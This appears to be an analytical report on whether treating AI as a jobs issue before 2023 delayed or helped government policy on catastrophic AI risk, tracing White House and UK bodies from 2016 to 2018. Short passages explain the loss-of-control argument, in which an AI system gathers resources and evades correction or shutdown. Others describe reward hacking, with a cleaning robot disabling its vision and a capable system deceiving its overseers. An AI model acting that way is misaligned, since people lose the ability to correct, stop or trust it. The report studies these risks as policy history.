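# Did treating AI as a jobs issue before 2023 delay or help government policy on catastrophic AI risk?

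## The two claims and what would count as evidence for each

Governments began to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) as a policy subject in the 2010s, and for about ten years job loss was the large effect they discussed most readily. In 2023 they began to discuss a much wider range of effects. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. At the end of October the US president, Joe Biden, signed a 63-page executive order on AI. According to TIME (2023), its subjects included the risks of the most powerful AI systems, the effects of automation on the labour market, and civil rights and privacy.

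The first claim is that governments' focus on jobs in the decade before 2023 delayed policy on catastrophic risk, because it left them with no experts on the danger of losing control of AI and no office responsible for it. The second is that concern about jobs led governments to create their first AI offices and advisory bodies, which officials built on in 2023. Both claims are hard to test, and both could be partly true.

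### How AI reached governments as a jobs question

AI research changed course in 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed what neural networks (software loosely modelled on the brain) could do on graphics chips. Private investment followed, and within a few years products from medical diagnosis tools to self-driving cars had arrived or looked close. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were open to automation. People had long worried about machines replacing workers, and ministers now had a figure they could quote.

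Governments were also already organised to deal with jobs. They had labour ministries, unemployment statistics and retraining schemes, so an official who believed the forecasts knew which department to contact. Baum (2018) observed in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that political leaders tend to favour near-term issues, and that AI researchers who raised such issues therefore found "a welcome audience in social policy circles". The preference persisted in surveys of local US officials in 2022 and 2023, in which 76 percent of respondents favoured retraining for people at risk of losing work to automation (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Only stricter data privacy rules had more support among the measures listed.

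In this report, "automation framing" means treating AI in policy mainly as a cause of job loss, wage change and retraining needs. This is narrower than treating AI as an economic issue. A national strategy focused on growth from AI, winning a technological race or ethical principles may barely mention jobs, and counting it as automation framing would decide the question by definition rather than by evidence.

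### What loss of control means

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over events. It includes misuse, such as someone building a weapon with an AI system's help, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

The usual argument for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously is that developers train a system towards an objective but only indirectly influence what the finished system pursues. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and hard to reach after a shutdown. A system that could take this into account in its planning could therefore gather resources and evade correction, almost regardless of its objective. If it also outmatched the people trying to stop it, they might not get a second chance. The worry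 is mainly about general AI (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

Philosophers still dispute the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes it as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI, challenges recent versions of it, and calls for support that matches the policy interest the risk now attracts. Who is right partly determines whether a late start did any harm, but doesn't affect whether there was a late start or why.

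People warned about losing control of AI long before 2023. Baum quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew a burst of attention to the subject in 2014. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that the physicist Stephen Hawking and several colleagues voiced the same concern that year, nine years before the March 2023 open letter that asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". So officials could have heard the warning from 2014 at the latest. Much of the dispute about delay, though, concerns the difference between hearing a warning and having a proposal to consider.

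### The claim that the jobs question delayed policy

In its strongest form the claim goes like this. Ministers met AI as a labour-market problem, so they hired and consulted people who understood labour markets, and handed the subject to departments for business, employment and skills. Warnings about loss of control reached these people and looked like science fiction, or like somebody else's business. When the chatbot ChatGPT made the matter pressing at the end of 2022, governments had nobody able to judge the danger and no office with a duty to deal with it, and they had spent the years in which they could have built both. For all this to hold, three things have to be true:

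1. The automation framing dominated official thinking about AI.
2. It displaced loss-of-control risk, or filtered it out.
3. Without it, governments would have acted sooner.

No published work seems to make this claim in full. It combines partial statements from people who mostly had something other than jobs in mind. Baum describes the general mechanism, remarking that near-term issues such as economic growth commonly drown out long-term ones, even one as large as global warming. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) adds that early framings of AI could harden and lock policy into a path. The nearest thing to a verdict on an actual government is *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a British report sponsored by the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. It says that government channels failed to anticipate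 the course of AI, and that advisers did not pick up the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, or its use in large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. But the report attributes this to Britain drawing its advice from institutions where neural networks had long been out of favour, and does not blame the jobs debate.

There is already some doubt that the automation framing dominated AI policy in the United States. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* analysed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that economic and geopolitical problems drew attention, while events and indicators that pointed to social and ethical concerns drew very little. His later article, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), names economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in AI policy. The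 economic frame includes growth and competitiveness as well as jobs, so showing that the automation framing dominated would require separating jobs from the other two.

Displacement is hard to establish because silence about a risk has many possible causes. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, described governments caught off guard by facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software. If officials lacked the skills to follow even these existing problems, a general shortage of technical expertise might explain their silence on loss of control, and the jobs debate would have displaced nothing. Concern for one subject also need not crowd out concern for another. In the survey of local US officials, 72 percent wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, almost as many as wanted retraining. This is only weak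 evidence against displacement, because officials can support both policies in a survey without having time to work on both, and wanting systems to be "safe, robust and fair" is quite different from worrying about loss of control.

The third condition, earlier action, requires a reason to think that governments would have acted sooner if they had not treated AI as a jobs issue. Whittlestone and Clark offer some support for this. They pointed out in 2021 that published "scaling laws", which relate a system's performance to the data and computing power its makers use, already gave a rough indication of what future systems could do, so a government that had been measuring progress would have had some warning. The reasons people actually gave for waiting count against it. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports two common ones, that AI was still at an early stage and that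 clumsy rules could hold back its benefits. Both would have applied just as well if governments had not been focused on jobs.

### The claim that the jobs question enabled policy

The opposing claim, at its strongest, starts from the observation that governments rarely build anything for a danger most officials consider remote. They do build for unemployment. Concern about jobs gave politicians a respectable reason to set up AI offices, appoint advisers, commission reports and learn the vocabulary. When the danger came to look less remote, there were people to call, committees to convene and mandates to stretch, and work that would have taken years took months. This too needs three things to be true:

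1. Concern about jobs created the bodies in question.
2. The efforts of 2023 used them.
3. Those efforts would otherwise have been slower or weaker.

The claim that it helped also has to be assembled from several sources. Baum comes closest to stating it, arguing that making policy for near-term AI "can create processes and competencies of relevance for long-term AI". In his account, legal scholars learn the technical details, demand grows for people with AI backgrounds in policy posts, and institutions set up for AI governance stay useful as the technology changes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that policies and collaborations begun on short-term issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes. In 2016 the White House had similarly held that working on present AI risks was the best way to prepare for long-term ones. Stix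 and Maas, although they worried about lock-in, thought existing regulatory initiatives could often serve as second-best tools for new AI problems, and they preferred this to waiting for purpose-built ones.

All four statements are predictions made before 2023. They are useful for forming hypotheses, but none is evidence that what it predicted happened. They also concern near-term AI policy in general, not just jobs. Baum's near-term issues include discrimination, military uses and the safety of self-driving cars as well as disruption of labour markets, so a body that grew out of an ethics debate would confirm his prediction without meeting the first condition of the "enabled" claim.

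The second condition can fail even where the bodies existed, if the people in charge in 2023 bypassed them. Macon-Cooney and colleagues recommended something similar for Britain. They wanted the government to dissolve its AI Council, an advisory committee, and to let its new AI taskforce build its own team rather than "simply inherit existing units". Yet in the same report they wanted to keep and improve the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which they thought was well placed to run scenario planning across departments.

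As for the last condition, ChatGPT shocked every government at once. A capable state with no AI office might have set one up within months, and in that case having an older body would have saved little time.

### Four things to look for

Four kinds of trace can be followed through each period.

**Ownership** means a named office with a written duty to deal with a risk. A line in an office's terms of reference counts, but a paragraph on general AI in a national strategy does not. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a lack of ownership in which nearly everyone in power imagines "that somebody else is going to solve the issue". This is the impression of campaigners against building superhuman AI, but remits and organisation charts can confirm or refute it for a given year.

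Governments also need **expertise**. Here that means only staff who can themselves test or assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Economists who forecast job losses don't count, nor do professors who visit twice a year. Whittlestone and Clark argued that convening outside experts was too ad hoc and too slow, and that measuring AI in-house would train public servants who could then advise other parts of government. Job advertisements, staff lists and budgets show whether governments built this expertise in-house.

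A **legal vehicle** is an existing law, bill or mandate to which new duties can be attached. In 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* already urged policymakers to appreciate the "breadth and depth" of existing de facto AI policy. Legislation is slow, and a government that can amend a bill already in progress may act a year or more sooner than one that has to draft a new bill. But the vehicle can also be a poor fit, because a law that covers particular uses of AI has no obvious place for a duty to test a general-purpose model before anyone uses it.

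Then there are **networks of people**: advisers, officials and researchers who know one another and can be brought together quickly. They need separate treatment from expertise because they often sit outside government and can outlast the office that first funded their meetings. Stix and Maas give the example of technical and social scientists who formed a community in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. The community kept up links with American policymakers and Soviet scientists and held to a few concrete goals, and its work helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. For AI, the evidence of such networks is committee memberships, co-authored papers and career moves.

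The same evidence can support both claims. An office that had no responsibility for loss-of-control risk in 2021 is evidence for "delayed", but if it lent half its staff to a safety team two years later, it is also evidence for "enabled".

### Windows, paths and the history that did not happen

Political scientists have a standard explanation for why policy can stand still for years and then change within months. John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that policy changes when three streams converge, which *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) lists as problems, policies and politics. This means that people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists, and leaders have a reason to act. The short period when all three are present is called a policy window. If no window for catastrophic AI risk opened before ChatGPT, governments would have done little about it before 2023 whatever they thought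 about jobs, and the "delayed" claim is much weaker. The focus on jobs could still have affected whether governments had a proposal ready when a window opened.

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make it harder to change course later. An organisation hires for its first task, learns to do it, and acquires clients who expect more of the same. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) draws on earlier research into the AI policies of China, the United States, France and Germany, which found a self-reinforcing lock-in because investments had to produce returns and promises had to be kept. Both claims rely on path dependence. On the "delayed" claim, an office that grew up around skills policy is hard to turn towards anything else. On the "enabled" claim, the first step is the hard one, and a government that already has an AI office can give it a new duty far more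 easily than it could found a second office. Records are needed to establish which effect was larger, because the theory doesn't settle it.

Both claims also depend on what would have happened if governments had not treated AI as a jobs issue before 2023. A useful historical counterfactual changes as little as possible, so this one should remove the automation framing but keep the same technology, the same sceptical researchers and the same parties in office. Nobody can observe that history, but comparing countries is a rough substitute. If a country that worried little about automation began work on loss of control just as late as one that worried a great deal, the automation framing probably did not cause the delay.

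Some tests can refute a claim but do little to confirm it (methodologists call these hoop tests). If the "enabled" claim is true of a country, then some staff, money, powers or working relationships must have passed from the older bodies to the new efforts of 2023. Finding none would refute the claim. Finding a few borrowed civil servants would prove little, since any new government unit borrows people from somewhere.

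Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, would come close to proving a claim if found. For the "delayed" claim, it might be a dated memo in which an official rejects a proposal for work on loss of control because the AI unit exists to deal with employment. The absence of such a memo would count for little, because refusals of this kind mostly happen in conversation or consist of an unanswered email. Much of the available evidence is weaker than either kind. Biden's 2023 order covers both workers and the most powerful AI systems, which would be unsurprising if labour policy had helped bring about safety policy, but also if the drafters had simply put everything to do with AI into one document.

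Both claims can be partly true because they concern different periods. The automation framing may have kept loss of control off the agenda until 2022 but also left behind an office that sped up the work in 2023. The answer may also differ by country or by indicator. For example, a government's earlier efforts may have given it a legal vehicle but no expertise. Both claims can also be false. Ministers may have created their AI bodies to promote industry, with jobs a minor theme in most of them, and work on catastrophic risk may have started in 2023 because of ChatGPT's release. In that case, the automation framing had little effect on policy either way.

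## 2013–2016: the White House studies jobs and general AI together

In 2016 the White House studied job loss and general AI in a single initiative that lasted less than eight months. If attention to jobs crowded out attention to loss of control, some sign of it should appear in this initiative.

Neither subject was new in Washington. According to *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, published by the think tank ITIF, speakers at its mid-2015 panel thought that machines with superhuman intelligence might be 5 to 150 years away. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said that AI could be catastrophic for humanity if people handled it badly. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed that safety work should already be under way, but warned that talk of doomsday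 could cause research funding to dry up or provoke a backlash against the field.

The government's interest in AI grew partly out of its work on data. In 2014 and May 2016, the Obama administration published reports on "big data", the analysis of very large amounts of information, and on what it meant for privacy and civil rights. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the administration's first report on AI, built on three of these earlier reports and took up the concerns raised in them about fairness and accountability. So concern about employment was at most one of the AI report's origins.

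### A subcommittee of twenty agencies

On 6 May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across executive departments. Its members were to coordinate the agencies' work, give technical and policy advice, and monitor the development of AI in industry, research and government.

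Labour policy had a small place in this design. The Department of Labor was one of twenty departments and agencies that the National Science and Technology Council listed as members, alongside Defense, Energy, Transportation, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Seven White House offices also took part, including the Council of Economic Advisers. The co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. Labor was also poorly equipped to lead on AI. Its research budget was $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health, and the subcommittee wrote that this limited the department's capacity to explore uses of AI.

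Garris's 2017 slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the charter as seven functions. These cover research coordination, the government's own use of AI, standards, testing and privacy. They also cover education, training and the diversity of the technical workforce, but not job loss. Such documents can't show who dominated the meetings, but they suggest that the White House set up the subcommittee to coordinate science and technology policy, not to deal with unemployment.

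### Workshops and submissions

The Office of Science and Technology Policy then held five public workshops with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July. One was on "Technology, Safety, and Control" and another was on social and economic impacts. The other three covered law and governance, AI for social good, and emerging topics. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

At the safety workshop in Pittsburgh, officials heard about problems of control from people who worked on AI systems. One speaker was Dario Amodei, first author of the new paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. The paper used the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes, which might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. Researchers call this reward hacking. The robot might also behave well in training but dangerously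 in a new building, or make serious mistakes because people could not check its work often enough. The National Science and Technology Council reprinted the paper's list of five such problems. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that because nobody could see clearly how the algorithms worked, the best protection was to list possible bad outcomes and write specialised tests for each.

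In June the White House also asked for public comments, and it received 161 by the deadline of 22 July. Respondents generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduced extracts on safety and the long term, in which the respondents disagreed widely. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and school debating clubs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of researchers, reported that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence. But it also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions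 in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

Soares, writing for MIRI, responded to the point about sentience by saying the concern was that a system might pursue its programmed goals all too well when those goals did not match what people had intended. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to remove a learning system's incentive to resist human interference. OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow wrote that public funding could help researchers deal with such problems early.

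The people most worried about loss of control were therefore asking mainly for research. Soares recommended against broad regulation. In these extracts, nobody asks for an office responsible for dealing with the risk, or for government staff who could test advanced systems. MIRI chose the extracts from a much larger set, so another respondent may have asked for one or the other. But if the White House had no such proposal to consider, the jobs debate isn't needed to explain why it didn't adopt one. In terms of John Kingdon's three streams, some officials had recognised a problem, but the available proposals were for grants.

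### General AI in the October report

The subcommittee's report came out on 12 October 2016 with 23 recommendations. It discussed general AI briefly but directly. The National Science and Technology Council saw "a broad chasm" between general AI and the specialised systems of the day. It also described how AI systems might design better ones, with machines quickly becoming far more capable than people. In the worst version of this scenario, humans would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

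The Council's Committee on Technology accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about general AI "should have little impact on current policy". The committee added that it was prudent to pay some attention to the possibility, but that these concerns should not be the main driver of AI policy.

This counts against the second condition of the "delayed" claim, that the automation framing displaced loss-of-control risk or filtered it out. Officials described the risk in print and gave it a low priority. They cited the forecast as their reason and did not mention employment. Officials don't always publish their real reasons, but a dated explanation from the responsible committee is better evidence than the later silence of other bodies.

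The forecast was more confident than the evidence in the report justified. In the covering letter, two senior White House officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. Elsewhere, the subcommittee cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave general AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. Another footnote cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The subcommittee called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but predictions of a long wait were just as uncertain.

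President Barack Obama took much the same position in a *Wired* magazine interview that autumn, which MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He said he had talked to people such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk who feared superintelligent machines, and he saw "some prudence" in developing benchmarks that would show when general AI was getting close. If general AI took three decades or five to arrive, he said, later generations could see it coming and work out what to do.

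### The capacity claim

Besides its forecast, the Committee on Technology gave two arguments for its assessment. It argued that near-term and medium-term policy should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It also argued that the best way to build capacity for long-term risks was to work on "the less extreme risks already seen today", such as those to security, privacy and safety, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities. This second argument, the capacity claim, resembles the "enabled" claim, except that the committee did not list job loss among the present risks. An official could have cited it to defend a software-testing programme, but it offered little support for the idea that a retraining scheme would prepare the government for general AI.

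The claim has merit because officials often have to act before anyone knows which forecast is right, and a measure that is useful either way is easier to defend than one that depends on a single outcome. Present and future safety problems also overlap. Rewarding a measurable stand-in for what designers want could produce both a robot that hides messes and a far more capable system that deceives its overseers, so methods developed on the first might help with the second. The subcommittee recommended that agencies recruit senior technical experts and exchange staff with universities, and either measure could have added to the expertise that governments later lacked.

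At the subcommittee's request, an interagency task force also wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies.

The weakest premise is that the government would have time to build specialised capacity before general AI arrived. Near-term policy is the same on both assumptions only if this is true. If officials had expected general AI in ten years, and had needed most of that time to hire a testing team, pass a law and negotiate with other countries, they would have had to start at once. The two policies would then have differed a good deal. The capacity claim therefore depended on a forecast of when general AI would arrive, even though it seemed to make that forecast unimportant.

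The claim also requires skills to carry over from one risk to another. That is plausible for computer security and for testing learned systems, but less so for handling privacy complaints or biased sentencing software. The National Science and Technology Council wanted agencies to start from existing regulation wherever it covered a risk. Its main example was the Department of Transportation, which was building expertise on self-driving cars and drones. This approach makes sense for cars and drones, but a government could follow it in every sector and still employ nobody able to assess a general system that belonged to none of them.

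Finally, the argument did not commit anyone to building the capacity. The phrase "almost exactly the same" allows for some measures that would be worthwhile only if the fears were justified. The committee did not say what these were when it made the argument, and it gave no one the job of working on them. The argument itself also included no test for when officials should turn from present risks to later ones, so someone could repeat it every year, however close general AI had come.

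### How people received the report

MIRI, one of the safety research organisations most worried about loss of control, called the result "very promising" and found the recommendations on general AI reasonable. It hoped they would help start a deeper conversation among researchers. Its approval is good evidence that the White House had not dismissed its concerns. But MIRI had asked for research and advised against broad regulation, and it got roughly what it requested, so its approval is no evidence that research alone was enough.

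The opposing view comes from a single opinion post published the same month, HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*. The post accepted the logic of the capacity claim but disputed the premise it depends on, that "the long-term concerns of AI really are long-term". It acknowledged that the research plan had a subsection on long-term safety and on keeping AI systems' goals in line with human ones, but complained that a robust programme of research and regulation for these risks "has not yet arrived". It still judged the report a step in the right direction. Neither the post nor MIRI complained that the jobs debate had crowded out discussion of these risks.

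In Britain, a House of Commons committee also published a report on robotics and AI in October 2016. Such a committee can press ministers to act, but it cannot create a government office or give one a new duty. The American report could influence government more directly because the officials who wrote it worked at the agencies that would carry out many of its recommendations.

### A separate working group for jobs

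The subcommittee left the economic questions to others. In a short chapter on automation, the National Science and Technology Council called them important but "best addressed by a separate White House working group". In Recommendation 15, it asked for a follow-on report on AI and the job market by the end of the year. This division of labour counts against the claim that treating AI as a jobs issue delayed policy on catastrophic risk, because the officials responsible for AI did not have to spend their time on employment policy.

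The Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December 2016. Staff from five White House offices wrote it. These included the Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but not the Department of Labor.

Estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ran from 9 to 47 percent. Frey and Osborne reached the higher figure by judging whole occupations. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reached the lower one by looking at the separate tasks within each job, and concluded that machines could completely replace relatively few workers. The White House economists were more concerned about which workers would lose out. Using Frey and Osborne's method, they calculated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less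 than $20 an hour, but only 4 percent of those paying more than $40. They also estimated that self-driving vehicles could eliminate or substantially change between 2.2 and 3.1 million existing jobs. They proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for future jobs, and supporting workers through the transition with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance.

The reasoning was often close to that of the October report. The Executive Office of the President noted that most of its strategies "would be important regardless of AI-driven automation", which applies the capacity claim's argument to the labour market. It also treated the most extreme economic possibility much as the subcommittee had treated general AI. In a box headed "The End of Work?", it considered whether AI might drastically reduce the need for human labour and force society to find another way to share resources.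 It called this scenario speculative and included it to encourage discussion. White House officials thus seem to have been wary of remote scenarios in general, including those about jobs.

However, uncertainty led to different advice on jobs and general AI. A web post accompanying the White House's December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), said that specific predictions about the labour market were impossible, "so policymakers must be prepared for a range of potential outcomes". Nobody drew the same conclusion about general AI in October. A preference for jobs as a subject could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the government already ran schools, training schemes and unemployment insurance, which it could expand if the forecasts came true, but had nothing comparable to expand for loss of control.

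### The milestone recommendations and what became of them

The nearest the White House came to making someone responsible for general AI was in Recommendations 10 to 12. During the workshops, officials had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted their answers into three kinds of milestone:

- **Broader tasks.** A single system handles a wide range of loosely defined work, as a robot would if it could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
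- **Unified methods.** One technique works for applications that previously needed several.
- **Specific technical advances.** The most common example was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or how to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee would monitor AI, report regularly to senior administration leaders, especially on milestones, and keep the list of milestones up to date. It would also consider reporting to the public "when appropriate". Under Recommendation 11, the government would watch for milestones in other countries. Under Recommendation 12, companies would keep the government informed of progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon.

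Regular monitoring of this kind could have been valuable. Large language models later came close to the transfer-learning example, handling many languages and kinds of writing within one system, so officials who still kept such a list might have had something to report before ChatGPT. But the scheme only gave a named body a written task to observe and report on a development, and made no one responsible for dealing with a risk. The three recommendations set no threshold at which anyone had to act. They also relied on companies to volunteer information, although the subcommittee recognised that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

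The contrast with Recommendation 15 gives some support to the "delayed" claim. The jobs report had a deadline and came out within ten weeks, signed by five senior White House figures. The milestone reports were due only "regularly", and the administration that requested them left office in January 2017.

The subcommittee outlived it for a time. Garris's 2017 slides still listed monitoring milestones among the October report's themes, and by then a State Department official had joined him as co-chair. The charter was due to expire on 31 July 2017. In May 2018 the Trump White House created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of senior research officials. At its first meeting that June, the committee set up a machine learning and AI subcommittee under new leaders as its "operations and implementation arm", according to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will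 Focus On* (2018).

The National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* does not include the duty to watch for general AI. It gives the new committee five functions, which concern research planning, priorities, partnerships, access to data and computing, and coordination with other committees. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), the subcommittee's latest instructions were to work with another working group to update the 2016 research plan and devise a way to track how agencies carried it out. The revised plan, the council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), opened with the importance of American leadership in AI.

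No milestone report from after January 2017 has come to light, though officials may have written some, because Recommendation 10 called for reports to senior leaders and left publication optional. The change in written duties is firmer evidence that the monitoring lapsed. It does not suggest that the automation framing was the cause, because the Department of Labor lost its automatic seat in the move to the Select Committee, and the new National Science and Technology Council charter mentions employment only as "job creation", a hoped-for benefit of research partnerships. A change of administration and a stronger emphasis on research leadership fit the documents better.

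Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research body, provided some continuity. He co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan, and two years later Defense One reported that he was a member of the Select Committee.

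## 2017–2020: why the first AI offices and advisory bodies were created

Governments founded most of their early AI bodies between 2017 and 2020. The claim that treating AI as a jobs issue enabled policy on catastrophic risk can hold only if governments founded these bodies because they were concerned about jobs. The best place to check is the founding documents, which set out what the new staff had to do, though ministers may also have had motives they did not publish.

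Nearly all of these documents discuss the workforce. Sometimes the drafters had in mind people who might lose their jobs to machines, such as lorry drivers who would need retraining. More often they meant the engineers and researchers whom companies could not hire fast enough, a shortage that a visa scheme could help to fill. Only the concern about job losses belongs to the automation framing.

### Britain's industrial strategy

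In January 2017 the British government published a consultation paper on industrial strategy that picked out AI as a promising industry. Two months later the government commissioned an independent review from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech. Their report, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, came out on 15 October. According to the UK government (2017), it proposed ways to stay ahead of the competition and spread the use of AI across the economy.

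The Office for Artificial Intelligence first became publicly known through a job advertisement. UKAuthority's *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge* reports that the business and digital policy departments wanted a deputy director on a two-year contract at £65,000 to £80,000. The post was part of the government's promotion of AI "as an engine of future economic growth", in the words of Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel*.

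The business department, known as BEIS, published the main founding document the following spring. BEIS's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) was an agreement with companies and universities worth up to £950 million, of which about £600 million was newly allocated. It announced three bodies:

- **The Office for AI** would create and deliver the AI strategy from inside government.
- **The AI Council** would bring together leading figures from industry and universities, with ministers also represented. It would oversee the deal, encourage industry to act and advise the government.
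- **The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation** would advise on the ethical use of data, including in AI. Its initial budget was £9 million, according to the UK government.

Job loss does appear in the deal. The last of its four broad aims was to help people develop skills for future jobs, partly through retraining and research into the effects of automation. The wider industrial strategy also included a National Retraining Scheme, starting with £64 million for digital and construction training. For comparison, the deal put £93 million into robots and AI for places such as nuclear sites and deep mines.

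Most of the deal's measures on people addressed the shortage of specialists. BEIS promised at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025, and the government had already doubled the annual number of visas for "exceptional talent" to 2,000. One university had told officials that it turned away 13 suitable candidates for every master's place. Hall and Pesenti's review had not covered robotics, although robots were central to public worries about automation. That may have been a division of work, since other reviews covered robotics, but it would have been an odd choice for a review prompted by fear of job loss.

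The Office and the Council would probably still have been created if nobody in government had worried about automation. A defender of the "enabled" claim could argue that growth policy is a form of jobs policy. The Sector Deal did promise "good jobs and greater earning power for all", and a minister worried about automation might well have preferred to talk about the jobs AI would create. But the government was making similar deals at the time with the life sciences, construction and car industries. These deals were a standard tool of industrial policy, and AI qualified because ministers expected it to add up to £200 billion to the economy by 2030.

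Later descriptions of the Office's work also suggest that jobs were a minor concern. In January 2019 the digital minister, Margot James, told the House of Commons that the Office's role was to encourage dialogue between departments and the wider public sector (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2019)). A year after the deal, the UK government said the Office was responsible for delivering the deal's commitments and overseeing the AI and Data Grand Challenge, one of four programmes in the industrial strategy. The challenge's first mission concerned the prevention and early diagnosis of chronic disease. IAB UK's *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by a trade body for digital advertising, lists "future of work" after ethics and governance in one of the Office's three strands. So the Office had some responsibility for the future of work, but this does not seem to be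 why it was founded.

The size of these bodies is harder to establish. In January 2022 a member of Parliament asked for the Office's budget for the coming financial year. The science minister, George Freeman, replied that departments were still settling it, and that the Office reported to directors in both of its parent departments (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). The unit that succeeded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had about 33 full-time staff in spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). That was six years after the Centre's founding, so the figure is only a rough guide to its earlier size.

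### Washington in 2017

In the United States, the Trump administration at first played down the danger to jobs. In March 2017 an Axios journalist asked the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, whether he was worried about AI displacing workers. Mnuchin answered "not at all" and said it was 50 or 100 years away (Fortune, 2017). His answer caused outrage. The accounting firm PwC had just estimated that 38 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation by 2030, and another new study had found that each robot added between 1990 and 2007 eliminated 6.2 jobs.

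Mnuchin later retracted the remark before the House Ways and Means Committee (Inverse). He said he had been thinking of something like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, and he accepted that technology was changing work and that "our workers do need to be prepared" (Axios). If that is what he meant in March, he was dismissing human-like AI rather than job loss.

Either way, his first answer makes it hard to argue that the automation framing dominated the new administration's thinking. The retraction slightly supports the claim that treating AI as a jobs issue delayed policy on catastrophic risk, because Mnuchin had to concede that automation was a present concern for workers but could still treat human-like machines as science fiction. However, this was only one politician correcting one remark, and he was answering a question about jobs.

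Some members of Congress took more interest, and on 12 December 2017 a bipartisan group introduced a bill in both chambers that became known as the FUTURE of AI Act. Its lead sponsor in the House was John Delaney, a Democrat who co-chaired the House AI Caucus, an informal group of members with no power to make policy. Todd Young, a Republican, was one of the sponsors in the Senate. Senator Young's office (2017) complained that no part of the federal government "has ownership of the advancement of this technology". The sponsors therefore wanted an office responsible for AI's progress rather than for a particular danger.

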